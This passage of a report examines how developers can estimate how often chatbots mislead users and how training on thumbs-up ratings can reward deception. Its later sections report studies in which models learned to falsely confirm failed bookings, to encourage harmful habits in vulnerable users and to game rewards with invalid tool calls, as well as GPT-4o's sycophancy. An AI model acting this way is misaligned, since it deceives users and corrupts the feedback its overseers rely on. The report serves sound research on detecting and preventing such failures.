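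The crosswise model is a variant that needs no spinner. Respondents get two yes-or-no questions, the sensitive one and a harmless one with known odds, such as whether their mother's birthday is in January, February or March. They report only whether their two answers are the same or different. This would suit a chatbot survey, since users have good reason to doubt that the result of a spinner on the developer's own website stays secret.

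Researchers often judge these methods by whether more people admit to something, assuming that a higher figure is closer to the truth. *More is not always better* tested that assumption by comparing what people said about cheating in dice games with whether they had cheated. None of the methods it tested, including several forms of randomised response and the crosswise model, did better overall than a direct question. The crosswise model reduced false denials, but it also made honest players appear to confess. Without a record of who had cheated, researchers would have taken those false confessions as a sign that the method worked.

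A developer could run the same kind of check by giving the survey to users whose conversations it has already reviewed, including some who received only correct answers, and seeing how often each method gets their experience wrong.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides individual answers in a simpler way. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and the other sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. If the averages are 1.60 and 1.78, the estimated share is 18%.

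Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates. The harmless statements included having received a top mark and planning to attend a summer course. One group's list also included having cheated in assignments or tests by using ChatGPT. From the list responses, the researchers estimated that 23.7% of students had cheated this way, whereas 9.6% of the control group admitted it when asked directly.

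The 14-point difference is weaker evidence that students hid their cheating than it looks, because its margin of error is about the same size. The true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to 28 points. Nguyen and Goto also had no record of who had cheated. Their higher figure is nearer the truth only if people count the statements honestly and the added statement doesn't change how they respond to the others.

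Their results for smaller groups give reason for doubt. They estimate that about 33% of women in their later years of study had cheated, and report that this was 43 points higher than among women in their first two years. That implies an estimate of about minus 10% for the newer students. A negative estimate can arise by chance in a small group, or because some people who see the sensitive statement report a lower total to distance themselves from it.

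The method found no hidden intention to cheat, since about 22% of students planned to do so according to both the list and the direct question. If shame caused the gap for past cheating, it should have caused one for planned cheating too. Fear of punishment may be a better explanation, because the university could expel repeat offenders but had no rule against intending to cheat. Chatbot users face no penalty for having believed a false answer, so they may have less reason to hide it than these students had to hide cheating.

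A list can also fail to hide a person's answer. If it has four harmless statements and one sensitive one, anyone who answers "five" has admitted to the sensitive one. Nguyen and Goto included one statement that most students would accept and another that most would reject, so that few would agree with all of them or none. Even a well-designed list needs a large sample. If answers vary about as much as theirs did, a survey with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points. With an estimate of 18%, the true figure could be anywhere from 9% to 27%.

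### Asking about other people

A cheaper indirect method is to ask people what others do. *Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers'. Reported use rose to almost 90% when the question was about other students. Alex Imas, one of the researchers, explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that people may understate their own use because they feel bad about it, but have less reason to understate other people's.

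That was about 30 points higher than the figure for the students themselves. As the US public broadcaster KQED points out, they may have understated their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both. The method is even less suitable for asking about false answers, because students can see classmates using AI but a user rarely knows whether a friend has believed something untrue. Many people also think others are easier to fool than they are, which would raise the figure even if nobody felt ashamed.

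### A short questionnaire for chatbot users

For most developers, a direct question in a private form is the best starting point. Randomised response and list experiments need far more people and estimate only how many users were misled, so they can't show what the AI's false answers were about or how users found out. A developer with a very large sample could also use one of these methods to check the results of the direct question.

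The form could begin, "We want to know how accurate the assistant's answers are. Confident mistakes can mislead anyone, including people who know the subject well." The company should also tell users truthfully on the form whether it will connect their answers to their accounts.

| Question | Answers to offer | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Since 1 January, have you used the assistant for any of these? | Health, money, law, travel, work, other people, something else | Helps people remember |
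| 2. Have you since found out that something it told you was wrong? Please include cases you aren't sure about. | Yes, no, not sure | Asks about an event |
| 3. In a sentence, what did it tell you? | Comment box | Lets someone remove complaints about speed or tone |
| 4. What did you think when you first read it? | It was right, I had doubts, I knew it was wrong | Separates misled users from those who only saw an error |
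| 5. How did you find out? | Checked it, someone told me, something went wrong, the assistant corrected itself | Shows which errors users can discover |
| 6. Whom did you tell? | Nobody, friends or family, colleagues, the company | Separates admitting it from reporting it |
| 7. If you didn't tell the company, why not? | Didn't know how, too much effort, no point, too minor, felt foolish, private subject | Compares shame with other reasons |
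| 8. Would you say the assistant misled you? | Yes, no, not sure | Leaves the label until last |

People who answer "no" to question 2 should skip to the end. Question 7 should let people choose more than one answer and list the options in random order, so that "felt foolish" isn't always near the bottom. The developer should first test the form on a few dozen people and ask them to explain their answers, because the most common problems are misunderstandings that designers don't foresee.

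Someone counts as a misled user who has found out if they answer yes to question 2, describe a claim in question 3 that was in fact false, and say in question 4 that they had thought the answer was right. Question 8 is not used in the count. If many of these people answer "no" to it, they are rejecting the word it uses rather than denying that the experience happened.

These methods can reveal only what users already know. Suppose a survey reaches 1,000 misled users, of whom 300 have found out. If 60% of those 300 would admit it when asked bluntly, the survey would count 180 people. Perfect wording, complete privacy and a spinner that everyone trusts would raise that to 300. The other 700 would still truthfully answer that they had found nothing wrong.

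## Estimating how much deception the feedback misses

A developer estimating how many people its model misled has to account for users who never reply. Every method of doing this combines data with assumptions. Stronger assumptions make the estimate more precise but less credible. The economist Charles Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

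Most of what follows uses one invented example. A chatbot has 100,000 conversations in a month, each with a different user, and the developer wants to know in how many of them the chatbot misled the user.

### Worst-case bounds

Suppose users rate 1% of the conversations and mark 5% of those as misleading, which makes 50 out of 1,000. The ratings contain no information about the other 99,000. If none of those misled anyone, the true rate is 0.05%. If they all did, it is 99.05%. In general, if z is the share of conversations with a rating and m is the share of those marked misleading,

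z × m ≤ true rate ≤ z × m + (1 − z)

The gap between the low and high ends of the estimate equals the share of conversations without a rating. Collecting even ten million conversations would not narrow it if the rating rate stayed the same.

Manski published this bound in 1989. The statistician William Cochran had used the idea in 1953 but, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. Most researchers instead assume that the missing answers resemble the ones they have, which here would give a rate of 5%. Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible when researchers only observe what people choose to do, and thumbs ratings are data of that kind.

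Election polls have similarly low response rates. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) reanalyses a US presidential poll from the summer of 2024 that reached 1,532 voters, about 1.4% of those the pollsters tried to contact. Among those who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the estimate becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

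For a chatbot, even 99.05% is too low as an upper limit, because the bounds account for users who gave no rating but assume that the ratings given are correct. Some of the 950 conversations that users rated but didn't mark as misleading may have misled them without their noticing.

### Following up a random sample

The developer can narrow the range by choosing conversations at random and contacting the users, whether or not they rated anything. Suppose it picks 10,000, checks the facts in them and asks each user whether they believed any false claim. If 60% reply and 4% of those were misled, the lower end is 0.6 × 4% = 2.4%. If everyone who ignored the request was misled, the upper end is 2.4% + 40% = 42.4%. Because the sample is random, this range applies to all 100,000 conversations, with a small margin for chance.

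A second round of follow-up, which survey statisticians call double sampling, narrows the range further. The developer picks 1,000 of the 4,000 people who didn't reply and tries much harder to reach them, by telephone or with a payment. Suppose 800 now answer, and 80 of them were misled. Then between 8% and 28% of the original non-repliers were misled, depending on how many of the remaining 200 were. Non-repliers are 40% of the sample, so the overall rate lies between 5.6% (2.4% + 0.4 × 8%) and 13.6% (2.4% + 0.4 × 28%). This range still doesn't depend on any assumption about the people the developer failed to reach.

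Knowing why people didn't reply can help too. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) estimates how common HIV was in a study in Malawi where many test results were missing. Some were missing because staff had been careless or the person had moved away, which the researchers treated as unrelated to HIV. They then needed worst-case assumptions only for the other missing results.

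If 25 of every 100 emails in the first round had bounced, the developer could exclude them. It would then have replies from 60 of the remaining 75 people, or 80%, and the range would be 3.2% to 23.2%. But some of those addresses may have stopped working because users closed their accounts after a bad answer. In that case, being misled would have made some users unreachable, and the true rate could lie outside the range.

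The developer can also assume a limit on how much non-repliers differ from repliers. When Dominitz and Manski assume that support for Trump was between 0 and 10 points lower among people who didn't respond, the margin of error in their poll falls from 49.3 points to 5.1. In the chatbot example, assuming that non-repliers were misled between one and three times as often as repliers gives a range of 4% to 7.2%. The top of that range depends on the factor of three, which should be based on evidence such as the results of the second round of contacts.

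### Weighting by the chance of rating

Instead of contacting silent users, the developer can give more weight to ratings from the kinds of user who seldom rate. *A note on the optimum allocation of resources* (2023) describes the version that national statistical offices customarily use. They group people with similar chances of responding, estimate the chance for each group, and divide each answer by it. For ratings, the formula is

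estimated misleading conversations = sum of 1 / p over all conversations marked misleading

where p is the estimated chance that a conversation of that kind gets a rating.

| | Daily users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Chance of a rating (p) | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Rated | 800 | 200 |
| Marked misleading | 32 | 18 |
| Weighted estimate | 2,000 | 4,500 |

Each complaint from an occasional user stands for 250 conversations, and each complaint from a daily user stands for 62.5. The weighted total is 6,500 conversations, or 6.5%, compared with 5% before weighting.

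This corrects for occasional users rarely rating, but not for misled users rating less often than other users of the same kind. Suppose the model misled 9,000 occasional users, who rate only 0.2% of the time because most haven't noticed. They would send 18 complaints. If the other 41,000 sent 182 ratings, the table would look the same, even though the true total would be 11,000.

Dominitz and Manski call weighting useless when nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, because it leaves the worst-case range as wide as before. How much harm weighting does in practice depends on how much those people differ from the people who responded. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) could check this in *Selection in Surveys* because they had linked a survey about work to official records for the whole population. Participants and non-participants had very different labour market outcomes,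 even after the researchers corrected for characteristics they could observe. A developer who corrects feedback using good records of each user's language, country and subscription should expect the same problem.

### Selection models

A selection model is meant to estimate how a person's chance of staying silent depends on the answer they would have given. This requires something that changes how many people reply without changing what happened to them, such as a payment offered to a random half of the sample. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), a survey of academic researchers, invitations with no payment and no reminder had a response rate of 1.9%. A payment and two reminders raised it to about 4.5%.

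Suppose the developer emails two random groups of 100,000 users and offers one group a gift card.

| | No gift card | Gift card | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,000 | 4,500 | 2,500 |
| Misled | 60 | 210 | 150 |
| Share misled | 3% | 4.7% | 6% |

The gift card persuaded 2,500 more people to reply, and 6% of them had been misled, twice the share among people who replied without one. The developer can therefore reject the assumption that whether people reply is unrelated to whether they were misled.

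The method still requires an assumption about the 95.5% of users who ignored both offers. If the rate of deception levels off at 6% among more reluctant users, the overall rate is about 5.9%. If it keeps rising in a straight line, the AI misled well over half of all users. Both assumptions fit the table, so the choice between them depends on the statistical model rather than the data. The method works better when more people reply, because less of the estimate then depends on extrapolation.

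Dutz and colleagues' model allows for two hidden differences between people that affect whether they take part. It gave ranges or single estimates that were narrower and closer to the truth than those from other methods. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (2024) uses a simpler model that needs only reminders. It compares people who answer the first request with people who answer a later one. Its estimates are less precise, but the paper recommends it over uncorrected figures when nobody randomised payments. A developer that has already sent a survey with reminders could apply this model to the replies it has.

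### Two overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the next catch carry a mark. A developer can estimate the number of misleading conversations in the same way, by comparing two lists of them. Suppose users sent 120 reports that proved correct, a separate review of transcripts found 400 cases, and 12 cases are on both lists. The review therefore found 10% of the reported cases. If it also found 10% of the unreported ones, the total is 4,000.

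estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) / cases on both

The estimate depends heavily on its small denominator, the overlap of 12. Chance alone could easily have produced that overlap if the long-run average were as low as 6 or as high as 21, so the estimate ranges from about 2,300 to 8,000.

A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if the same blatant cases tend to appear on both lists. Suppose there are really 10,000 cases.

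| | Blatant cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reported by users | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| Found by review | 106 | 294 | 400 |
| Expected on both lists | 11.7 | 0.3 | 12 |

The formula still gives 4,000, but the true number is 10,000. The developer could in principle apply the formula separately to each kind of case, but the subtle cases would usually have no overlap, so the formula would divide by zero and give no estimate.

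The method can also overestimate how much deception the feedback misses. If the developer has removed users' identities and can't match some reports to their transcripts, it will miss part of the overlap. The same happens if users mostly report harm that occurred after the conversation and left no trace in it. Reviewers should work without seeing the reports, since looking first at conversations with a thumbs-down would inflate the overlap and lower the estimate.

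### A study with planted errors

The developer could measure the three rates in the complaint formula directly by giving volunteers errors that it has chosen. Volunteers would agree in advance that the assistant may make a few harmless mistakes over the next three months and that the researchers will correct them all at the end. The researchers would avoid errors about health, money and law, and use ones such as the wrong opening year for a bridge.

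1. The assistant gives the false answer in an ordinary conversation. A short task, such as writing a caption for a photo of the bridge, shows whether the volunteer believed it.

2. The feedback buttons work as usual for several weeks, with no reminder to use them.

3. The researchers ask when the bridge opened. Volunteers who now give the right year have found out. The researchers then ask whether the assistant had told them anything false.

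4. They check the feedback records, then tell every volunteer which answers were wrong.

Suppose 800 volunteers believe a planted error. Later, 200 know the truth, 150 of them say that the assistant got it wrong, and 15 of those have sent a rating or report. Then r is 0.25, a is 0.75 and s is 0.1, so 15 of the 800 complained, or 1.9%. Dividing the 120 correct reports from ordinary users by that share gives 6,400 misled users. With only 15 complaints, sampling error gives a range of about 3,900 to 11,400, so the developer would need several thousand volunteers for a useful estimate.

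The bigger problem is that the volunteers expect mistakes, so they'll probably check more answers than other users and may see reporting as part of their role. A wrong date for a bridge is also easier to check, and less embarrassing to have believed, than false reassurance about a marriage. These differences make the volunteers' complaint rate too high and the estimated number of misled users too low. The developer can detect part of the problem by checking whether the volunteers also report more real errors than other users.

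AARP's 2011 interviews with known fraud victims resemble this design, but the researchers didn't choose the frauds, so they couldn't test what each person believed at the time.

### How the Federal Trade Commission adjusts for unreported fraud

The FTC makes this kind of correction in its annual report to Congress, *Protecting Older Consumers*, and explains its method. Americans reported losing $12.8 billion to fraud in 2024. The FTC (2025) estimates that they lost either $31.3 billion or $195.9 billion, depending on its assumptions.

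The reporting rates are averages from Raval's nine fraud cases. On average, 2.0% of victims reported the fraud in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% did in cases where it was higher. For the upper estimate, the FTC divides reported losses by these rates. The $154 million in losses below $1,000 becomes $7.7 billion, and the $12.6 billion in larger losses becomes about $188 billion.

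For the lower estimate, the FTC assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. That group made up 13% of people who reported a loss but accounted for 93% of the money, so nearly the whole gap between the two estimates comes from this assumption. The two middle rows below apply the same method to other reporting rates.

| Assumed share of losses of $10,000 or more that people report | Estimated total for 2024 |
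|---|---|
| 100% (FTC's lower estimate) | $31.3 billion |
| 50% | $43 billion |
| 20% | $79 billion |
| 6.7% (FTC's upper estimate) | $195.9 billion |

We can't tell from the nine cases which row is right, because none had an average loss as high as $10,000. The FTC calls its lower estimate very conservative. Another reason the upper estimate may be too high is that the FTC applies 6.7%, which is a share of victims, to money. If people who lose $500,000 report more often than people who lose $2,000, the share of lost money that gets reported is larger than 6.7%.

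Neither figure is a worst-case bound. A worst-case range would start at the $12.8 billion that people reported, assuming the reports are accurate, and would have no upper limit, because victims who didn't report could have lost any amount. The share of a chatbot's users who were misled, by contrast, can't exceed 100%, so a developer's worst-case range does have an upper limit.

To estimate losses among people aged 60 and over, the FTC also has to estimate the ages of victims who didn't give one, who account for about 27% of the reported losses. It assumes that they were as old, on average, as others with similar losses, but notes that this may understate older people's share. When the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, more people gave their age, and reports from older adults rose the most.

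The newest report, from October 2026, covers losses in 2025. According to Rijo (2026), in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*, older adults reported losing about $3 billion, and the FTC estimates the real figure at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, or about 4 to 40 times as much. A few very large losses strongly influence both ends of that range. Inland News Today (2026) reports in *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* that 6% of the older people who reported a loss had lost $100,000 or more, and that they accounted for 70% of the money.

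### Reporting a range honestly

People who cite a range of estimates often repeat only one end of it. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that losses in 2024 could be "as high as $195.9 billion" and leaves out the lower estimate. Americans for Financial Reform's *As Trump Administration Dismantles CFPB, Consumers Face Rising Scams* also drops the "as high as" and gives $195.9 billion as the FTC's estimate. An earlier press release from the FTC itself put older adults' losses in 2023 at up to $61.5 billion. The only lower figure it gave was the $1.9 billion they had reported.

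Other estimates were single figures from the start. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1 and arrives at $148.2 billion for 2025. Manski calls such precision "incredible certitude" when the assumptions behind it are weak.

A developer can make its range harder to misquote by stating both ends and the assumption behind them in the same sentence. It should also show how the answer changes under stronger assumptions. For the invented chatbot, the report could include this table.

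| Assumption | Misled users per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Complaints are correct and all other conversations are unknown | 50 to 100,000 |
| Replies to the follow-up are accurate | 2,400 to 42,400 |
| Replies to both rounds of the follow-up are accurate | 5,600 to 13,600 |
| Misled users rate as often as similar users | 6,500 |
| Reports and transcript review catch cases independently | 4,000 |
| Volunteers notice and report errors as often as other users | 6,400 |

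The headline figure should be the range 5,600 to 13,600, because it depends least on guesses about silent users. The developer can also use it to check the other estimates. The two-list estimate of 4,000 falls below the range, which suggests that users and reviewers are catching the same blatant cases. The weighting and planted-error estimates, 6,500 and 6,400, fall inside it, but their close match doesn't confirm either one, because both methods tend to give figures that are too low.

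If managers insist on a single number, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint, because it minimizes the largest possible error. Here the midpoint is 9,600, which could be off by up to 4,000 in either direction. Managers often don't need a single number, though. If a fix would be worth making even if only 5,600 users were misled, the developer can start on it without knowing whether the true number is twice as high.

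### Comparing models when r and a are unknown

A developer choosing between two versions of a model can sometimes tell which misleads more people without knowing how many either one misleads. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), which studies poverty in Australia, points out that worst-case bounds can still support comparisons even when they are wide. Suppose 90% of each version's users reply to a follow-up, and 15% of the repliers using version A were misled, compared with 2% of those using version B. Depending on whether none or all of the non-repliers were misled, the total is between 13.5% and 23.5% for A and between 1.8% and 11.8% for B. These ranges don't overlap, so A misleads more people whatever happened to those who didn't reply. With a 60% response rate, the rates among repliers would have to differ by more than about 67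 points for the ranges not to overlap.

Comparing two versions of a system by their complaint counts assumes that misled users are equally likely to complain about either one. The developer can work out how wrong that assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose equal numbers of randomly assigned users try each version, and A receives 200 complaints about false answers while B receives 100. B misleads fewer people unless its misled users are at most half as likely to complain as A's. A difference that large is unlikely if the two versions write in a similar style, but possible if B is far more fluent.

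Sometimes the developer knows which way r has probably moved. If B is more convincing than A, users misled by B should notice less often. So if B still draws more complaints, it almost certainly misleads more people. If B draws fewer complaints, the developer can't tell whether it misleads fewer people or its misled users just notice less often.

The same principle applies to comparisons over time. Between 2024 and 2025, the lower end of the FTC's range for older adults' losses rose by about 32%. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports that the upper end rose by as much as 47%. The upper end is nine times the lower, but both grew at broadly similar rates because the FTC made the same assumptions in both years. The growth rate is still wrong if victims became more willing to report, as chatbot users might after a developer redesigns its feedback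 button.

Checking random samples of conversations from both versions does not depend on r or a, because no user has to notice or admit being misled. But it compares how often the versions give false answers, and a more persuasive version can mislead more people with the same number of false answers. To compare how many users each version misled, the developer also has to ask a sample of the people who received those answers whether they believed them.

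## Deciding whether to train a model on feedback with missing complaints

Missing complaints can do more damage in training than in monitoring. A developer that underestimates how many people its model misled can correct the figure later. But training on the same ratings changes the model to get higher ratings, and a false answer that few people complain about may receive higher ratings than an honest one.

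### How silence becomes a reward

Suppose an assistant tries to book a restaurant table and the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. The assistant can reply "I could not do this", or it can falsely claim to have booked the table. The developer scores a thumbs-up as +1, a thumbs-down as −1 and silence as 0. Training then makes the reply with the higher average score more likely. All the rates below are invented.

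1. People dislike hearing that their request failed. The honest reply gets a thumbs-up from 2% of users and a thumbs-down from 10%, so its average score is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08.

2. Users who never find out that the claim was false are pleased with it, and 5% of them give a thumbs-up. They make up a share 1 − r of all users, so they add 0.05(1 − r) to the false claim's score.

3. The rest find out. A share a of them are willing to admit that they believed the claim, and 10% of those give a thumbs-down. This subtracts 0.10·a·r.

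score of the false claim = 0.05(1 − r) − 0.10·a·r

| Find out (r) | Willing to say so (a) | False claim | Honest reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | −0.10 | −0.08 | Honesty |
| 100% | 50% | −0.05 | −0.08 | Deception |
| 30% | 100% | +0.005 | −0.08 | Deception |
| 30% | 50% | +0.02 | −0.08 | Deception |

In the second row, every user knows the claim was false, but half of them keep quiet. Their silence scores 0, which is higher than the honest reply's average, so the false claim scores higher overall even though no user was pleased with it. With these rates, the honest reply can score higher only if more than 80% of the users who find out are willing to say so. Even if all of them are willing, at least 87% of users have to find out.

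Real users rate far less often than this, but that doesn't change which reply scores highest. If everyone rated a tenth as often, every score would shrink to a tenth of its size.

### Other ways to treat silence

The developer could instead drop unrated conversations and use the positivity rate of the rest. The honest reply gets 2 thumbs-ups for every 10 thumbs-downs, a rate of 17%. If everyone finds out about the false claim, the reply that made it gets no thumbs-ups, so its rate is zero even if half of the users keep quiet, and the honest reply scores higher.

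If only 30% of users find out that the claim is false and half of those will say so, the claim gets a thumbs-up from 3.5% of users and a thumbs-down from 1.5%, a positivity rate of 70%.

A developer could also count only positive reactions, as Han and colleagues did with Love Reactions. Complaints then have no effect, so it doesn't matter whether users are too ashamed to make them. The table shows how many users have to find out that an answer was dishonest before training favors honest answers.

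| Treatment of silence | If everyone who finds out will say so | If half of them will |
|---|---|---|
| Silence scores 0, a thumbs-down −1 | More than 87% | Honesty never wins |
| Unrated conversations dropped | More than 71% | More than 83% |
| A thumbs-up scores 1, all else 0 | More than 60% | More than 60% |

Developers choose how to treat silence, and that choice can determine whether the same users' ratings reward honesty or deception. None of these choices protects honesty if only 30% of users find out about the deception.

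Counting only positive reactions also penalises answers that are correct but unwelcome. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to offset the problem.

Dropping data is also risky, because a model can learn to produce the cases its developer drops. Cursor, a code editor company, trains its coding model Composer on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid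 calls as failures. If a chatbot's developer drops unrated conversations, the chatbot could similarly learn to report failures in long, vague replies that users don't bother to rate.

### Why correcting the complaints is not enough

A developer that has estimated r and a might try to correct for the missing complaints. If r is 0.3 and a is 0.5, only 15% of misled users know the claim was false and are willing to complain, so each complaint about a false claim should count 6.7 times. The false claim's score then falls from +0.02 to 0.035 − 0.10 = −0.065, which is still higher than the honest reply's −0.08. The developer would also have to remove the thumbs-ups from people who still think they have a table.

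It would also need to distinguish complaints about false claims from complaints about honest bad news. If it counted every thumbs-down 6.7 times, the honest reply's score would fall to about −0.65.

Reweighting by topic has a different weakness. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes a method for data in which dissatisfied users rate more often than satisfied ones. It groups conversations by topic and weights each group's ratings by its share of all conversations. But it defines a good answer as one that a person would rate as satisfactory, so even if it worked perfectly, it would count a convincing false confirmation as good until the user found out it was false.

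### Experiments with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that training on ratings can teach a model to deceive. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and old model by today's standards, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the newly trained model.

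In one setting, users asked for help booking flights, hotels, restaurants or events. The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error. They tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error. Over a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

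These conversations ended before any simulated user could arrive at a hotel and find no reservation, so r was effectively close to zero in training. The experiment therefore supports the part of the calculation about users who don't find out they were lied to. It doesn't test shame, because no simulated user discovered the lie and kept quiet about it.

In another setting, users discussed problems such as gambling, smoking or theft with a chatbot acting as a therapist. Only 2% were vulnerable, meaning they gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. It identified the vulnerable users from profiles that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but it could also use irrelevant clues. In a version where half the users were vulnerable and the profiles differed only in favourite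 colour, it learned to encourage the people who liked red.

A developer that looked only at averages would probably miss such behaviour. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

Their attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results.

- They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the harmful behaviour fell only slightly, but the model did better on the standard tests and so looked safer than it was.
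- They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter was worse at spotting.

Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned the harmful behaviours. But no real people took part, and the researchers call some features of their settings unrealistic, including the booking tool that always fails. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. A 2024 experiment on models of this size is a poor guide to what current models would learn. Current models could learn worse behaviour if they are better at finding what earns a high rating.

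### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, but it gives no results for a version trained without that feedback, so we can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

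The company also relied on users' approval when it decided to release the update. People in the A/B test liked the new model, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive data from users. It finished the rollout on a Friday and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. It has since said it will block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests look good.

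Shame may have played no part in this, since someone who enjoys being told that their business idea is brilliant has no complaint to report. User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem quickly, so ratings can still be useful for detecting problems even when they make a poor reward for training.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users discover a falsehood after a few days, but it won't help when they never discover it or when they keep liking an assistant that is bad for them.

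### Whether users prefer less accurate assistants

The calculation assumes that users rate honest bad news lower than a pleasing falsehood. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) supports this assumption. Participants consistently rated made-up answers as less accurate than genuine ones, yet a made-up answer could satisfy them more than a refusal. Explaining the refusal made them more satisfied, but only when refusals were rare.

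*GAUGE* (2026) found that satisfaction ratings did not predict whether AI agents had completed their tasks. A human panel rated the agents' conversations with simulated users. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations the panel rated as satisfactory, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness did not predict success any better. But the panel members were judging conversations they had not taken part in, and a real customer would eventually notice if a refund never arrived.

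People can sometimes tell when a response is wrong. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants rated incorrect responses 0.35 points less useful than correct ones, and the average rating was about 5.5. Training on ratings like these would slightly favour correct answers.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and one had no special instructions. The researchers first tested how well each version kept to the truth when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. They then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rate it on five-point scales.

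| Version | Correct under pressure | Result in the user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction and trust |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

The objective version's average satisfaction score was 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. A developer that trained on these ratings would move away from the most accurate version but would have no reason to move towards the strongly sycophantic one, because extra flattery did not raise satisfaction further.

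Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so the participants weren't choosing falsehood over truth. The instructions changed the assistant's warmth as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner, which a developer could fix without making it less accurate.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with part of this problem by giving all their assistants the same instructions on tone. They had 500 people discuss personal matters with a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one and a challenging one, without saying which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest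 to talk to, whereas people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

The same team ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those with a sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful throughout than those with a neutral one, and felt increasingly understood. They also became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. Few people would attribute a change that small to a chatbot, so even after three weeks they would probably rate the sycophantic assistant higher.

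### What a preference model learned

Preference models often learn from paid annotators' judgements as well as users', which could weaken or strengthen the bias in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated Claude conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received positive ratings more often than average. They then tested whether a preference model also favoured such answers.

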